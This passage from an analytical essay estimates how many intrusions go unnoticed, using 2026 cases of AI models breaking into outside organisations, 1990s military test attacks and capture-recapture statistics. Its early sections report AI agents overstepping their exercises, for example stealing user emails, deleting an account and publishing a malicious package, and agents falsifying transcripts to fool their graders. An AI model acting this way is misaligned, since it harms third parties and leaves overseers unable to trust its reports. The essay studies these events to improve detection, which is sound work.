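| The January victim did not notice | 1 of 5 | 29% | 4% to 64% |
| The January victim noticed | 2 of 5 | 43% | 12% to 78% |
| None of the five unknowns noticed | 1 of 9 | 18% | 3% to 45% |
| All five unknowns noticed | 6 of 9 | 64% | 35% to 88% |

The missing answers matter as much as the small sample, and five phone calls could supply them. The lower estimates seem more likely, because a victim that had noticed a break-in would probably have told someone, and neither company mentions hearing from one. This is weak evidence, though, because a victim might not have known whom to contact, as Hugging Face didn't, and a smaller firm might have fixed the flaw and said nothing.

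All of these figures may be too high, because the one success in the data is part of the reason the data exist. Hugging Face had already noticed the intrusion when OpenAI compared notes with it and recognised what its own models had done. OpenAI's disclosure then led Anthropic to begin its search. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, OpenAI might still have worked it out from the credentials in the agents' files, but it might not have, and then Anthropic might never have looked. Without Hugging Face, the known answers are 0 out of 3, which gives an average of 20% and a 95% probability that d is below 53%.

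It is also unclear what counts as noticing an intrusion. Mythos 5 got into the security company by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package in under an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. PyPI had detected the package, but the security company still did not know that an intruder had used its credentials to get into its database.

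A security team at an AI company may care more about how often it notices intrusions by its own models than about how often the victims do. Nobody at Anthropic noticed any of the four incidents at the time. By the same method, 0 out of 4 gives a 95% probability that Anthropic's chance of noticing such an incident was below 45%. But all four happened in exercises that came from the same supplier and had the same kind of misconfiguration, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

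### Why Hugging Face noticed and the others did not

The most sophisticated attack was detected while simpler ones were missed, the reverse of what one might expect. OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability on their way to Hugging Face, which caught them. Claude's victims did not notice it getting in through weak passwords and other basic mistakes.

Part of the explanation is the number of actions each attacker took, which can matter more than skill. Anthropic's timelines suggest that in the three incidents it analysed closely, the models took very roughly 100, 150 and 470 actions against their victims, compared with 17,600 in the attack on Hugging Face. If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being noticed (an invented figure), the chance of discovery would be 1% for 100 actions, 5% for 470 and 83% for 17,600. The counts are not strictly comparable, since a single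 command can touch thousands of machines, and Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets before it found a way in. But the gap is wide enough that the number of actions alone could explain the pattern, even if all the victims were equally watchful.

They probably were not. Basic techniques work only on organisations that have neglected basic security, and an organisation that leaves a debugging page open to the public is unlikely to have anyone reading its logs. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had 433 users. In one run, the model downloaded all their email addresses and deleted an account. It also found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created, so the company had apparently failed to notice those instances too. Hugging Face, by contrast, had an automated system to detect anomalies. The security company fits this explanation less well because its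 business is finding malicious software, although a scanner that deliberately runs suspicious packages is unusually exposed.

The agents also used this skill mostly on systems other than Hugging Face's. They got onto the internet through a previously unknown vulnerability in a server that OpenAI ran. Against Hugging Face, they used leaked credentials and flaws they found in its data-processing software, and they made thousands of failed attempts. Finding new flaws got them further into the company and gave its defenders more activity to detect.

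Comparing a large and a small intrusion at the same organisation would be the best way to separate the effect of footprint from that of the defender's quality. Two intrusions at Hugging Face may be such a pair. On 26 May, in unrelated research, other OpenAI agents used leaked credentials to create repositories on Hugging Face and run small relay programs there. OpenAI lists these steps to the minute and mentions no reaction from Hugging Face. If Hugging Face missed them, it missed a small intrusion in May and caught a huge one in July, which would be strong evidence that detection depended on footprint. But Hugging Face might have noticed the May intrusion without telling anyone, and its defences may have improved by July.

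### How far these cases resemble other attacks

The attackers in these cases made little effort to hide from their victims. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. OpenAI's agents worked hard at concealment, but they were trying to fool the software that graded their exercise. METR found that the agents had falsified about 7% of the transcripts it examined, each in a few small places, and that a small part of the activity was missing from the data. Even an attacker's own log can therefore have gaps. The victims mostly missed these intruders, and would presumably do worse against one that tried to hide from them.

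Other differences point the opposite way. A criminal who encrypts a company's files and demands a ransom reveals the break-in, and one who sells stolen data may be discovered when the data appears on a market. The models were looking for the answer to an exercise, and in most cases they left once the run ended. Their victims, like the victims of spies, therefore had fewer chances to find out than victims of ordinary crime usually get.

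The detection probability d also depends on the period it covers. Anthropic told the first three victims within about four months of the earliest attacks, and the January victim after seven months or more. Some of them might have discovered the break-ins themselves a year later if they hadn't been told. The estimate therefore applies best to short, quiet intrusions at ordinary companies over a few months. For those, a detection probability of about a quarter is a reasonable starting point, provided it is used with its interval of 4% to 64%. Defenders would have to stage attacks on their own systems to get a more precise estimate for them.

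### Catalogues of reported incidents

Anthropic searched every transcript it could find for incidents. Most collections of AI misbehaviour instead start from incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so they give no count of the cases that nobody noticed.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a careful list, included 44 cases by June 2026 in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It scored how far each agent overstepped and how much it deceived. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on three models. Companies reported the other two anonymously. Counting these incidents by developer would therefore mainly measure how much each developer publishes.

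METR notes that routine monitoring could have caught every agent in the catalogue, because none took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from logs. That is true of the 44, but it is weak evidence about agents in general, since an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not have got into the catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. At least one serious incident had been missed when METR first collected these cases for a report on February and March 2026. Opus 4.6 had carried out its break-in in January, but nobody at Anthropic read the transcript until August.

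Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more widely. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that the AI system's developers or users do not share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. They searched the social network X for posts containing screenshots of AI conversations or links to them, screened and scored each one out of 9, kept those that scored at least 5, and removed duplicates. They identified 698 incidents from 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026, or about 0.4%. This share is meaningless as a rate because the search terms had already selected posts about AI misbehaving.

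Shaffer Shane and colleagues' main finding is that monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period. Posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, a figure they use to check whether people had simply started talking about the subject more. If reporting grows in proportion to discussion, the remaining rise is 4.9 / 1.7, or about 2.9-fold. Some of that could come from more people using agents, or from users getting better at recognising misbehaviour. The method also depends on a user seeing something odd and posting it, so it is worst at detecting scheming that succeeds. It could not have picked up any of Anthropic's four break-ins when they happened, because no user was watching.

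## Test attacks on US military computers: measuring detection directly

In the 1990s the US Department of Defense launched tens of thousands of test attacks on its own systems to see whether anyone would notice. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 were an unplanned test of the same thing, but with only nine victims.

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides the department's networks, started its test programme in 1992. Its staff tried to break into computers at military sites over the Internet, then checked whether each site had noticed and whether it had told DISA. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published the results in May 1996. GAO's *Information Security* (1996) gives these totals:

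| Stage | Attacks | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| DISA attacked | 38,000 | |
| DISA got in | about 24,700 | 65% |
| The site noticed | 988 | 4% |
| The site told DISA | 267 | 27% |

The sites noticed 4% of the successful attacks but reported only 1.1%. So d is 4% for a site's own administrators and 1.1% for a headquarters that hears only what the sites report. A company also has two rates if some of its alerts never reach the people who decide what to do, as happened at OpenAI before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

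### From test results to an estimate

Military sites officially reported 53 real attacks in 1992, 115 in 1993, 255 in 1994 and 559 in 1995. If they reported real attacks at the same rate as test attacks, then

attacks = attacks reported × (test attacks launched / test attacks reported)

The fraction in brackets is a multiplier, equal to 1/d. Here it is 38,000 / 267, or about 142, which gives about 80,000 attacks in 1995. For break-ins alone, the multiplier is 24,700 successful tests / 267, or about 93, which gives about 52,000 break-ins if all 559 reports concerned break-ins. GAO writes that about 1 in 150 successful attacks drew a response, but its figures give 1 in 93 for successful attacks and 1 in 142 for all attacks.

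With 267 reports, chance alone would change the multiplier by only about 12% in either direction, so the 1995 estimate would range from about 71,000 to 91,000. This range assumes that the tests were independent and that real attacks resembled them.

### The missing factor of three

DISA estimated that there were as many as 250,000 attacks in 1995, about three times what its tests imply. Smith (1996), in a mailing list post, multiplied 559 by 150, got less than 84,000, and could not tell where the extra factor of three came from. Howard (1997), in *An Analysis of Security Incidents on the Internet 1989-1995*, used rounder figures, got 70,000, and could not find the source of DISA's number either.

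Howard suspected that the official reports counted incidents, meaning groups of related attacks. In spring 1994, for example, two hackers made more than 150 intrusions at the Air Force's Rome Laboratory, and a site might well report them all as one incident. If the average report covered three attacks, the two estimates would agree.

DISA may instead have used a different reporting rate. GAO's published summary gives the share of attacks detected and reported as about 1 in 500, while the full report gives 1 in 150. DISA's 250,000 implies 1 in 447, which is close to the summary's figure. IEEE (1996), reporting on the Senate hearing about the GAO report, notes that the 65% success rate was somewhat lower than an earlier published figure. DISA had therefore released earlier test results, and it may have calculated the 250,000 from those. This explanation seems likelier because it accounts for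 both the 1 in 500 and the 250,000, but IEEE (1996) also describes the 250,000 as an acknowledged guess.

The number of "attacks" could also vary by a factor of three depending on how the word was defined. IEEE's account calls the 250,000 "probes". GAO told the Senate that Wright-Patterson Air Force Base alone received 3,000 to 4,000 attempts a month to access information, or about 42,000 a year. Six such bases would account for all 250,000. DISA's testers were trying to break in, so their multiplier can be used to estimate the number of serious attempts but not the number of casual probes. Multiplying 250,000 by DISA's 65% success rate to get 162,500 break-ins would also be wrong, because many of the real attempts were less determined than DISA's.

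### Did the tests resemble real attacks?

A multiplier from test attacks applies to real attacks only if defenders are equally likely to report both. If they are half as likely to report a real attack as a test, the true number of attacks is twice the estimate.

DISA's testers used techniques that anyone could find on the Internet, against weaknesses DISA had already publicised in its alerts. A capable attacker with an unfamiliar method would have been harder to notice. The installations had also requested the tests, so their commanders presumably cared more about security than most, and the tests covered less than 1% of the department's systems. All of this would make the estimate of 80,000 too low.

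Other differences would make the estimate too high. A site that had asked DISA for a test had less reason to report an intruder who was probably from DISA. GAO also points out that some real attackers are vandals who want their victims to know about the attack. DISA's testers presumably did no damage that would draw attention.

A separate Air Force test shows how much the measured reporting rate depends on the choice of test. In January 1995, according to Howard, the Air Force Information Warfare Center attacked 1,248 computers at 15 bases, and the bases reported 156 of the attacks, or 1 in 8. The centre then helped the bases improve their security and tested them again in April, when they reported 1 in 4.

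| Reporting rate | Where it comes from | Attacks on the department in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | Air Force test, April 1995 | about 2,200 |
| 1 in 8 | Air Force test, January 1995 | about 4,500 |
| 1 in 142 | DISA tests since 1992 | about 80,000 |
| 1 in 447 | Implied by DISA's estimate | 250,000 |

Howard offers several reasons for the gap between the two programmes. The attack methods may have differed, the Air Force tested fewer and more similar systems, and security may have improved by 1995. He adds that DISA stood to gain funding from alarming results. The Air Force bases may also have had stricter rules about reporting. This could explain much of the gap, because the sites DISA tested noticed 1 in 38 of its attacks but reported only 1 in 142.

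The April result also means that a detection rate can go out of date within months when defenders fix what the test reveals, though they don't always fix it. Route Fifty's *Directive will help shore up security, experts say* (1998) reports that two years after GAO's report, DISA staff acknowledged that the networks that had failed would still fail.

Neither programme's reporting rate should be applied to the whole department. Suppose half (an invented share) of the 559 reports came from the Air Force, which reported 1 in 8 attacks, while the other services reported 1 in 142. That would make about 2,200 plus 39,700 attacks, or 42,000 in total, roughly half the original estimate.

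### Counting attackers instead of attacks

A security team usually wants to know how many attackers it missed, and one attacker may make hundreds of attacks. Howard took DISA's 0.7% as the chance that any one attack is reported and applied the footprint formula from the first section, which treats attacks as independent. By this formula, an attacker who makes 10 attacks has a 7% chance of being reported, one who makes 100 has a 50% chance, and one who makes 1,000 is almost certain to be reported.

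On this basis, Howard (1998) concluded in *Security Incidents on the Internet* that the CERT Coordination Center, which collected reports from across the Internet, had missed at most 4% of severe incidents. The incidents he classed as severe lasted at least 79 days and involved at least 62 sites.

The weak point is the assumption that each attack is reported independently of the others. Suppose one site in 20 reports 14% of attacks and the other 19 never report any. The average is still 0.7%, but an attacker who attacks a single site 1,000 times has only about a 5% chance of being reported, because that site probably never reports attacks. An attacker who attacks 62 sites 1,000 times each has a 96% chance, because at least one of them probably does report attacks. Howard's conclusion is therefore fairly safe for attackers who spread widely, but much less so for a patient attacker with one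 target.

### Planted errors and stratified tests

The computer scientist Harlan Mills developed the same method to estimate how many errors remain in a program. Programmers plant known errors, let testers search, and see what share of the planted ones the testers find. If the testers find 40 of 50 planted errors and 200 real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real errors too, so the program had about 250 real errors and about 50 remain. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate correct confidence limits for the estimate.

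GeeksforGeeks' *Mills' Error Seeding Model* states the assumption on which it rests, that testers are equally likely to find a planted error and a real one. In that case, if a program has N real errors and S planted ones, and testers find r errors in all, the chance that exactly k of them are planted is

P(k) = C(S, k) · C(N, r − k) / C(N + S, r)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the same as drawing marked and unmarked balls from a bag. The assumption fails if someone plants simple slips while the errors that remain are subtle flaws in the design. The testers find most of the slips and wrongly conclude that they have found most of the flaws.

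The remedy is to plant several kinds and calculate a separate detection rate for each. For attacks, this means testing each combination of skill and footprint separately, which statisticians would call stratified seeding. The example below uses invented numbers, with 200 ordinary and 2 capable attackers found, as in the first section.

| Skill and footprint | Test attacks noticed | d | Real attackers found | Estimated total |
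|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, large footprint | 18 of 20 | 0.9 | 180 | 200 |
| Ordinary, small footprint | 8 of 20 | 0.4 | 20 | 50 |
| Capable, large footprint | 10 of 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Capable, small footprint | 2 of 20 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |

The separate rates give 262 attackers, 12 of them capable. A team that pooled all 80 tests would get a single d of 38 / 80, or 0.475, and would estimate 425 attackers, about four of them capable. That estimate would overstate the total by more than half and miss two thirds of the capable attackers.

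Grouping test attacks by skill and footprint may not be enough. When the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tested a federal agency in 2023, the defenders were looking mainly for signs of attack they already knew, which hampered them when the testers used other techniques (CISA, 2024). A test made up of familiar attacks would have overstated the agency's ability to detect attackers. A careful tester would therefore include unfamiliar methods in each group.

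An AI company could run such tests by opening accounts that look like ordinary customers' and using them for staged misuse. The misuse should be heavy on some accounts and slight on others. Accounts that imitate capable attackers need a cover story as convincing as GTG-1002's, and the analysts should not know which accounts are fake. Like the 559 official reports of 1995, published counts of banned accounts leave out undetected cases. The company can use them to estimate the total only if it also knows what share of its planted accounts it would have banned.

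### What twenty tests can show

The most important row of the table, capable attackers with a small footprint, is based on two detections in 20 test attacks. Treating every value of d as equally likely beforehand (a uniform prior), as for the victims of the 2026 break-ins, gives a beta distribution with an average of 14% and a 95% interval from about 3% to 30%. Finding one real attacker in that group could therefore mean there are between 3 and 33 in total. The Poisson uncertainty from the first section adds to this, because the team has found only one.

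The average multiplier under this distribution is (n + 1) / k, where n is the number of tests and k is the number noticed. If the team notices 2 of 20 tests, the average is 10.5. If it notices none, the formula divides by zero. The team can then be 95% sure that d is below about 13%, but the tests set no upper limit on the number of attackers it is missing.

If defenders noticed 20 of 200 attacks, the interval would narrow to about 7% to 15%. But 200 skilled attacks would take a lot of work, and running the same script 200 times would not help, because a team that misses it once will probably miss it every time. DISA's sample has this weakness to some extent, because its 38,000 attacks used a few publicised techniques on a limited number of sites.

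Testers can try the stages of an attack separately, such as getting in, finding passwords and copying data out. These short tests cost less than full intrusions and can be repeated far more often. If defenders have a 2% chance of noticing each of five stages, independently, they have about a 10% chance of noticing the attack at some point. Here too, the chances may not be independent, because a defender with no record of what happens on one machine may miss every stage that takes place there.

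### Recent official tests

CISA still runs red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. It publishes some as case studies for the lessons they offer defenders, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate for American organisations. They do show how widely results vary.

ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program* reports that the testers stayed on the federal agency's network for five months before telling its security staff. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, reports that in a test of a critical infrastructure organisation, the defenders found evidence of the testers' first moves but did not act on it promptly.

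The most informative case is a pair of simultaneous tests that CISA published in August 2026. Breached.company (2026) reports that CISA used largely the same methods against a government services organisation and a water organisation. The testers gained full control of both networks. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the government services organisation never detected the testers, while the water organisation isolated affected computers within minutes.

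Two of these four organisations noticed something, which with a uniform prior gives an average d of 50% and an interval of 15% to 85%. If only a prompt response counts, the score is one in four, and the interval is 5% to 72%. The paired test kept the attacker nearly constant and got opposite results, so d depends on the defender as much as on the attacker, and a company cannot assume that either estimate, or another organisation's rate, applies to it. The water organisation lost control of its network despite noticing quickly, so a high d does not mean that attackers fail.

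Assessments by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) come closer to stratified seeding, because they grade the simulated attackers as beginner, intermediate or advanced. In a 2014 exercise called Turbo Challenge, defenders at the US Transportation Command stopped an intermediate-level attack. DOT&E called it one of the few times that a military command had quickly detected and effectively countered an attacker of that level.

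### Attackers better than the testers

The main objection to measuring detection this way is that testers cannot imitate attackers more capable than themselves. Officials who run such tests accept this. In its report for 2018, as quoted by MeriTalk, DOT&E found that its red teams were having more trouble breaking into military systems, but it still saw a gap between them and the most advanced foreign attackers.

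DOT&E notes that many military exercises leave little room for realistic attacks, and gives five days as an example of a short exercise. A real spy may stay for months. If defenders had a steady 3% chance of noticing an intruder in any five days, they would have a 60% chance over five months, so a five-day test can understate d for a long intrusion. But an intruder with months to spare can also move more slowly and leave fewer traces per day, which a five-day test cannot reproduce.

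DOT&E has responded by working with the red teams to add staff, training and capabilities, ExecutiveGov reports. DOT&E says that by 2023 it was combining intelligence specialists with red teams that started work before the exercise began. An AI company could also give its testers its strongest unreleased model with the safeguards switched off. The testers would then have better tools than most real attackers, although they might still lack a foreign intelligence service's experience of staying hidden.

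A team could also look for a trend across skill levels. If it detects 60% of beginners, 30% of intermediate attackers and 15% of advanced ones, it might guess that it would detect 7% or 8% at the next level up. The true figure could be lower, because a better attacker might know a method that the team has no means of detecting.

Even if the gap remains, the tests can help set a minimum for the multiplier. An attacker who is better than the testers and leaves no more traces should be no easier to notice, so the testers' d is probably too high for that attacker and the multiplier too low. If a team notices about 10% of its best testers' quiet attacks, it should assume that there are at least ten quiet, capable attackers for each one it finds, though a small sample gives this estimate a wide interval. The objection does hold against setting a maximum, because the tests cannot rule out a group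 of attackers so much better than the testers that the team would never find any of them.

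## Repeat arrests: estimating offenders who were never caught

Police forces can use arrest records to estimate how many offenders they have never caught, although they can't run a test like DISA's, which planted thousands of fake attacks. If the police rarely arrest the same person twice, their chance of catching any particular offender is probably low and most offenders have probably never been caught, whereas frequent repeat arrests suggest that there are few others to find. This method is a form of capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and seeing how often they catch a marked one again.

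Bouchard and Tremblay (2005), in *Risks of Arrest Across Drug Markets*, applied this reasoning to 35,297 drug arrests in Quebec. They found that dealers were much more likely to be arrested than users. Crack and heroin dealers were less likely to be arrested than cocaine or marijuana dealers, so arrest records under-represent dealers of the more harmful drugs.

*Estimating Risks of Arrest and Criminal Populations* (Bouchard, Morselli and colleagues, 2019), a later study, covered amphetamine-type drugs in Quebec. The police had arrested 4,989 people, and the study estimated that 42,541 others were at risk of arrest (interval 36,936 to 48,145). It gives the visible share as 12%, which is 4,989 divided by 42,541. If the 42,541 are all additional people, the police had arrested 10.5% of the total. If everyone had the same 12% risk, only about 6% of those arrested, or 300 people, would have been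 arrested again. The study adjusted for age, gender and year of first arrest, so the real number may differ, but an estimate of this kind always depends on the small group of people who were arrested repeatedly.

### From repeat arrests to a total

Let m be the average number of times the police would arrest a given offender during the period. If arrests happen independently, the number of arrests follows the Poisson distribution from the first section, with m in place of μ. The chance of no arrests is e^(−m), so the detection probability is

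d = 1 − e^(−m)

The records leave out everyone with no arrests. Statisticians therefore use the zero-truncated Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of k arrests for someone with at least one:

P(k, given at least one) = e^(−m) · mᵏ / (k! · (1 − e^(−m)))

The average number of arrests per person in the records is then m / (1 − e^(−m)). An analyst works out this average from the records, solves for m, and divides the number of people caught by d.

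Suppose the police catch 900 offenders once, 60 twice and nobody three times (invented figures). That makes 1,020 arrests of 960 people, or 1.0625 per person arrested. This gives an average of m = 0.1225 arrests per offender, including those never caught, and means that d = 11.53% of offenders are caught at least once. The estimated total is 960 / 0.1153, or about 8,330 offenders.

This estimate is sensitive to a few unusual people. If the police had also caught three people three times each, the total would drop to about 7,700. In 1988 the statistician Daniel Zelterman proposed using only f₁, the number of people caught once, and f₂, the number caught twice. In a Poisson distribution, the chance of two arrests divided by the chance of one is m / 2, so

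m = 2 · f₂ / f₁

Here m is 0.133, d is 12.5%, and the total is about 7,700 whether or not anyone was caught three times. The uncertainty formula in *A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches* (Böhning and van der Heijden, 2009) gives a 95% range for the total of roughly 6,000 to 9,800. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 60 people caught twice.

Anne Chao had proposed another formula in 1987, which estimates the number never caught, f₀, directly:

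f₀ ≥ f₁² / (2 · f₂)

With the same figures, Chao's formula gives 810,000 / 120, or 6,750 offenders never caught and 7,710 in total. The two formulas nearly agree here, but Chao's still gives a lower bound if some offenders are harder to catch than others.

### Why the estimate is a minimum

To see why, let m vary from one offender to another, and write E[…] for the average over all offenders. The shares of offenders caught never, once and twice are

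p₀ = E[e^(−m)], p₁ = E[m · e^(−m)], p₂ = E[m² · e^(−m)] / 2

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, implies that p₁² is at most 2p₀p₂. Rearranging this and replacing the shares with counts gives Chao's formula. Apart from chance error, the estimate is correct if every offender has the same m and too low if m varies.

A few people with many repeat contacts can make the zero-truncated Poisson estimate too low. Böhning and van der Heijden give the example of 3,346 methamphetamine users who contacted treatment centres in Bangkok in 2001. Of these, 3,114 made contact once and 163 twice, while a few made contact as many as 12 times. These frequent visitors raise the average number of contacts, so the centres seem to reach a larger share of users than they do. The zero-truncated Poisson estimate is 15,325 users. Zelterman's and Chao's formulas, which are less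 sensitive to frequent visitors, give 33,664 and 33,091.

Dutch police records show the same effect. *Estimating the Size of a Criminal Population from Police Records* (van der Heijden, Cruyff and van Houwelingen, 2003) uses data from the five police regions with the best record-keeping. The table adds Chao's lower bound, calculated from the study's counts.

| | Illegal firearms, 1998–99 | Drunk driving, 2000 |
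|---|---|---|
| Caught once | 2,561 | 8,877 |
| Caught twice | 72 | 481 |
| Caught three or more times | 5 | 61 |
| Estimated total if all offenders have the same m | 44,201 | 78,710 |
| Chao's lower bound for the total | 48,185 | 91,333 |
| Estimated total after adjusting for known differences | 62,722 | 113,771 |

The last row lets m depend on age, sex, criminal history and police region. For example, police caught an estimated 10.6% of drunk drivers in Rotterdam and 6.1% in central Gelderland. Each useful variable that van der Heijden and colleagues added raised the estimate, because it revealed groups that the police seldom caught. For drunk driving, a statistical test still showed unexplained differences after all the adjustments, so even 113,771 is best read as a minimum.

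### Five hundred careful offenders

A minimum is useful only if it is close to the true number. Suppose the example has 7,710 offenders, as Chao's formula estimates, and 500 very careful ones join them, each with m = 0.002. The police can expect to catch about one of the 500, and will almost certainly not catch that person twice. So f₁ rises from 900 to 901, f₂ stays at 60, and the estimated total rises by 16.

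| Careful offenders added | Expected captures among them | Chao's estimate of the total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7,710 | 7,710 |
| 500 | 1 | 7,730 | 8,210 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 7,870 | 12,710 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 9,380 | 57,710 |

Each careful offender has a 1 in 500 chance of being caught, so the one who is caught should count as 500 people. The formula counts that person as about 16 because its detection rate is based on people caught twice, all of whom are ordinary offenders.

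The harder careful offenders are to catch, the more of them the formula misses. If the 500 newcomers' m were 2.84 times lower than the others', like the arrest rate of specialists in the Dutch DNA database, the estimate would rise by about 300, so it would count most of them. In the table, their m is 67 times lower, and the formula counts 3% of them.

In *Estimating the size of criminal populations*, Rossmo and Routledge (1990) used police records to estimate the numbers of fugitives and street prostitutes in Vancouver. They warned that such records are "virtually unaffected by a potentially large pool of cryptic criminals", and used independently collected data to correct for this.

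Van der Heijden and colleagues accept that their estimate leaves out people the police could never catch, such as someone with a gun safely buried at home, but argue that this hardly matters because a gun hidden that well is no threat to anyone. That argument is reasonable for guns, since a burglar has to take the gun out of the house to use it, but it doesn't apply to spies or hackers. An intruder can steal a company's data for years without anyone noticing, so the attackers the method leaves out may be the ones doing the most harm.

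### Different populations, identical records

Studying the whole pattern of captures to work out how m varies can fail to turn the minimum into an actual estimate, however much data there is. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models with very different population sizes can predict essentially the same records.

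Link gives an example in a reply to *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006). Suppose the police carry out four sweeps and catch 280 people once, 180 twice, 120 three times and 70 all four times. There may be two kinds of offender, with three quarters having a 25% chance of being caught in each sweep and the rest a 75% chance. The 650 people caught would then be 76% of a population of about 853. Alternatively, the chances may vary smoothly from person to person, following a particular beta distribution in which many people are very hard to catch. The 650 would then be 51% of a population of 1,280. Both explanations predict exactly these proportions, so even a thousand times as many arrests would not help anyone choose between them.

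The problem can arise even when nobody is almost impossible to catch. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, constructed two populations in which everyone had at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once in six attempts. These populations also produced identical records, although one had 22 unseen members for every 100 seen and the other had 15.

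Holzmann and colleagues proved that the records do determine the population size if the analyst already knows what type of distribution the chances follow. With four sweeps, for example, knowing that there are at most two kinds of offender is enough. Link replied that analysts usually choose the distribution for convenience and can't test the choice. Farcomeni and Tardella (2009), in *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, argue that a fuller statistical treatment overcomes the problem. Link's objection seems more important for a security team, because the team would have to know how well its most careful attackers hide, which is what it is trying to find out.

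Chao's formula avoids this dispute because the inequality behind it holds for any distribution of m. But it depends on other assumptions, and if those fail, the true number can be below the minimum it gives.

### What people do after an arrest

The most important of these assumptions is that being caught doesn't change a person's chance of being caught again. An arrest can easily change it, by sending someone to prison, frightening them into stopping or teaching them to be more careful. All of these reduce repeat arrests and make the estimate too high. If half of the 60 people caught twice in the example had given up after their first arrest, the police would have caught 930 people once and 30 twice. Chao's formula would then give a total of about 15,400, twice as many as before, although the number of offenders at the start was the same.

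The police can also change their behaviour. If they watch known offenders closely and so catch 120 of them twice instead of 60, the estimate falls to 3,900. Van der Heijden and colleagues read arrest reports and interviewed officers about people arrested at least twice, and concluded that any such effect was small. Most arrests for drunk driving, for example, came from roadblocks where the police checked every passing driver. The researchers had no similar evidence about how offenders changed their behaviour.

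The simplest version of the method also assumes a closed population, meaning that nobody joins or leaves during the period. Van der Heijden and colleagues point out that the method still works if people come and go, as long as they don't do so because of an arrest. Someone who offends for one month in a two-year period has a low m, and the estimate becomes a minimum for everyone who was active at any time in those two years. That may be far more people than were active on any one day. Roberts and Brewer (2006), in *Estimating the prevalence of male clients of prostitute women in Vancouver*, developed a version that explicitly allows for people entering and leaving.

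When someone is arrested only once, it is difficult to tell whether they stopped offending or became careful. Records often contain more people caught exactly once than a simple model predicts, which statisticians call one-inflation. The estimate is too low if these extra people are hard to catch, because many more like them were never caught, and too high if they are ordinary offenders who stopped after one arrest. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric empirical likelihood inference for abundance from one-inflated capture–recapture data*, warn that ignoring one-inflation can bias estimates upwards, and provide a test for it.

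Software such as the R package *singleRcapture* (2024) can fit Chao's and Zelterman's estimators as well as models with one-inflation. An analyst can use it to see how far their estimates differ, but needs evidence about what people do after an arrest to choose between them. Interviews with former offenders could provide some of that evidence.

### Do the police arrest skilled offenders less often?

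If skilled offenders were about as easy to catch as unskilled ones, the method would work fairly well for both. The most direct study of whether they are is Ouellet and Bouchard's *Only a matter of time?* (2016), which used interviews with 172 men in federal prisons around Montreal. The men filled in a month-by-month calendar of their crimes, earnings and arrests over the three years before their imprisonment. Ouellet and Bouchard measured skill by how much a man earned per crime, reasoning that because every crime risks arrest, a competent criminal earns more from each one.

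Men who earned more per crime had a lower risk of arrest. A man's risk was also lower in months when he earned more per crime than usual. The second result is more persuasive because it compares each man with himself, so fixed traits such as intelligence can't explain it. But skill didn't eliminate the risk of offending for longer. In the study's simplest model, each additional month of criminal activity raised the risk of arrest by 4.3%, and time remained a strong predictor after Ouellet and Bouchard accounted for earnings.

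Earnings per crime are an imperfect measure of skill. Ouellet and Bouchard note that the organiser of a drug shipment earns more than the courier and runs less risk, so the result may partly reflect a man's position in a criminal group. They also can't tell whether the men deliberately used their skills to avoid arrest.

A bigger problem is that every man in the sample was in prison, so the study could not include criminals who were never caught. It therefore can't provide evidence for Ouellet and Bouchard's claim that even the most successful offenders get caught eventually. Leaving out uncaught criminals probably makes skill look less protective than it is.

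Other evidence mostly agrees. *Evading Detection during Adolescence* (2021) followed first-time adolescent offenders and found that criminal experience and contacts, intelligence and expectations about the future all helped predict who would be arrested again, while parenting and neighbourhood disorder did not. Its finding on intelligence fits the American survey in the first section better than it fits the study of 13-year-olds.

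In the Dutch DNA data, Lammers and colleagues found that specialists' advantage in avoiding arrest depended heavily on the crime. Specialists in violence were arrested at 0.36 times the rate of offenders with no speciality, specialists in simple theft at 0.43 times, and burglars at 0.86 times. The researchers also estimated that about 35% of all these repeat offenders would still not have been arrested eight years after their first recorded crime.

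Ouellet and Bouchard cite research by Loughran and colleagues, which found that young offenders who thought they were less likely than others to be caught were more likely to be arrested.

Offenders with a low risk of arrest per crime can still be arrested often if they commit many crimes, as in the first section's footprint formula. Ouellet and Bouchard describe work by Blumstein and colleagues in which the most active offenders had the lowest risk per crime but the most arrests. They calculate from that work that the least active group of assault offenders had roughly 0.35 to 0.66 arrests a year and the most active had about 3.5 to 3.8.

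These studies suggest that skill typically reduces the risk of arrest by a modest factor, perhaps two or three, which Chao's formula could largely handle. But they all rely on data about people who were caught or left DNA behind, so they can't rule out a smaller group that is fifty or a hundred times harder to catch.

### Banned users who come back

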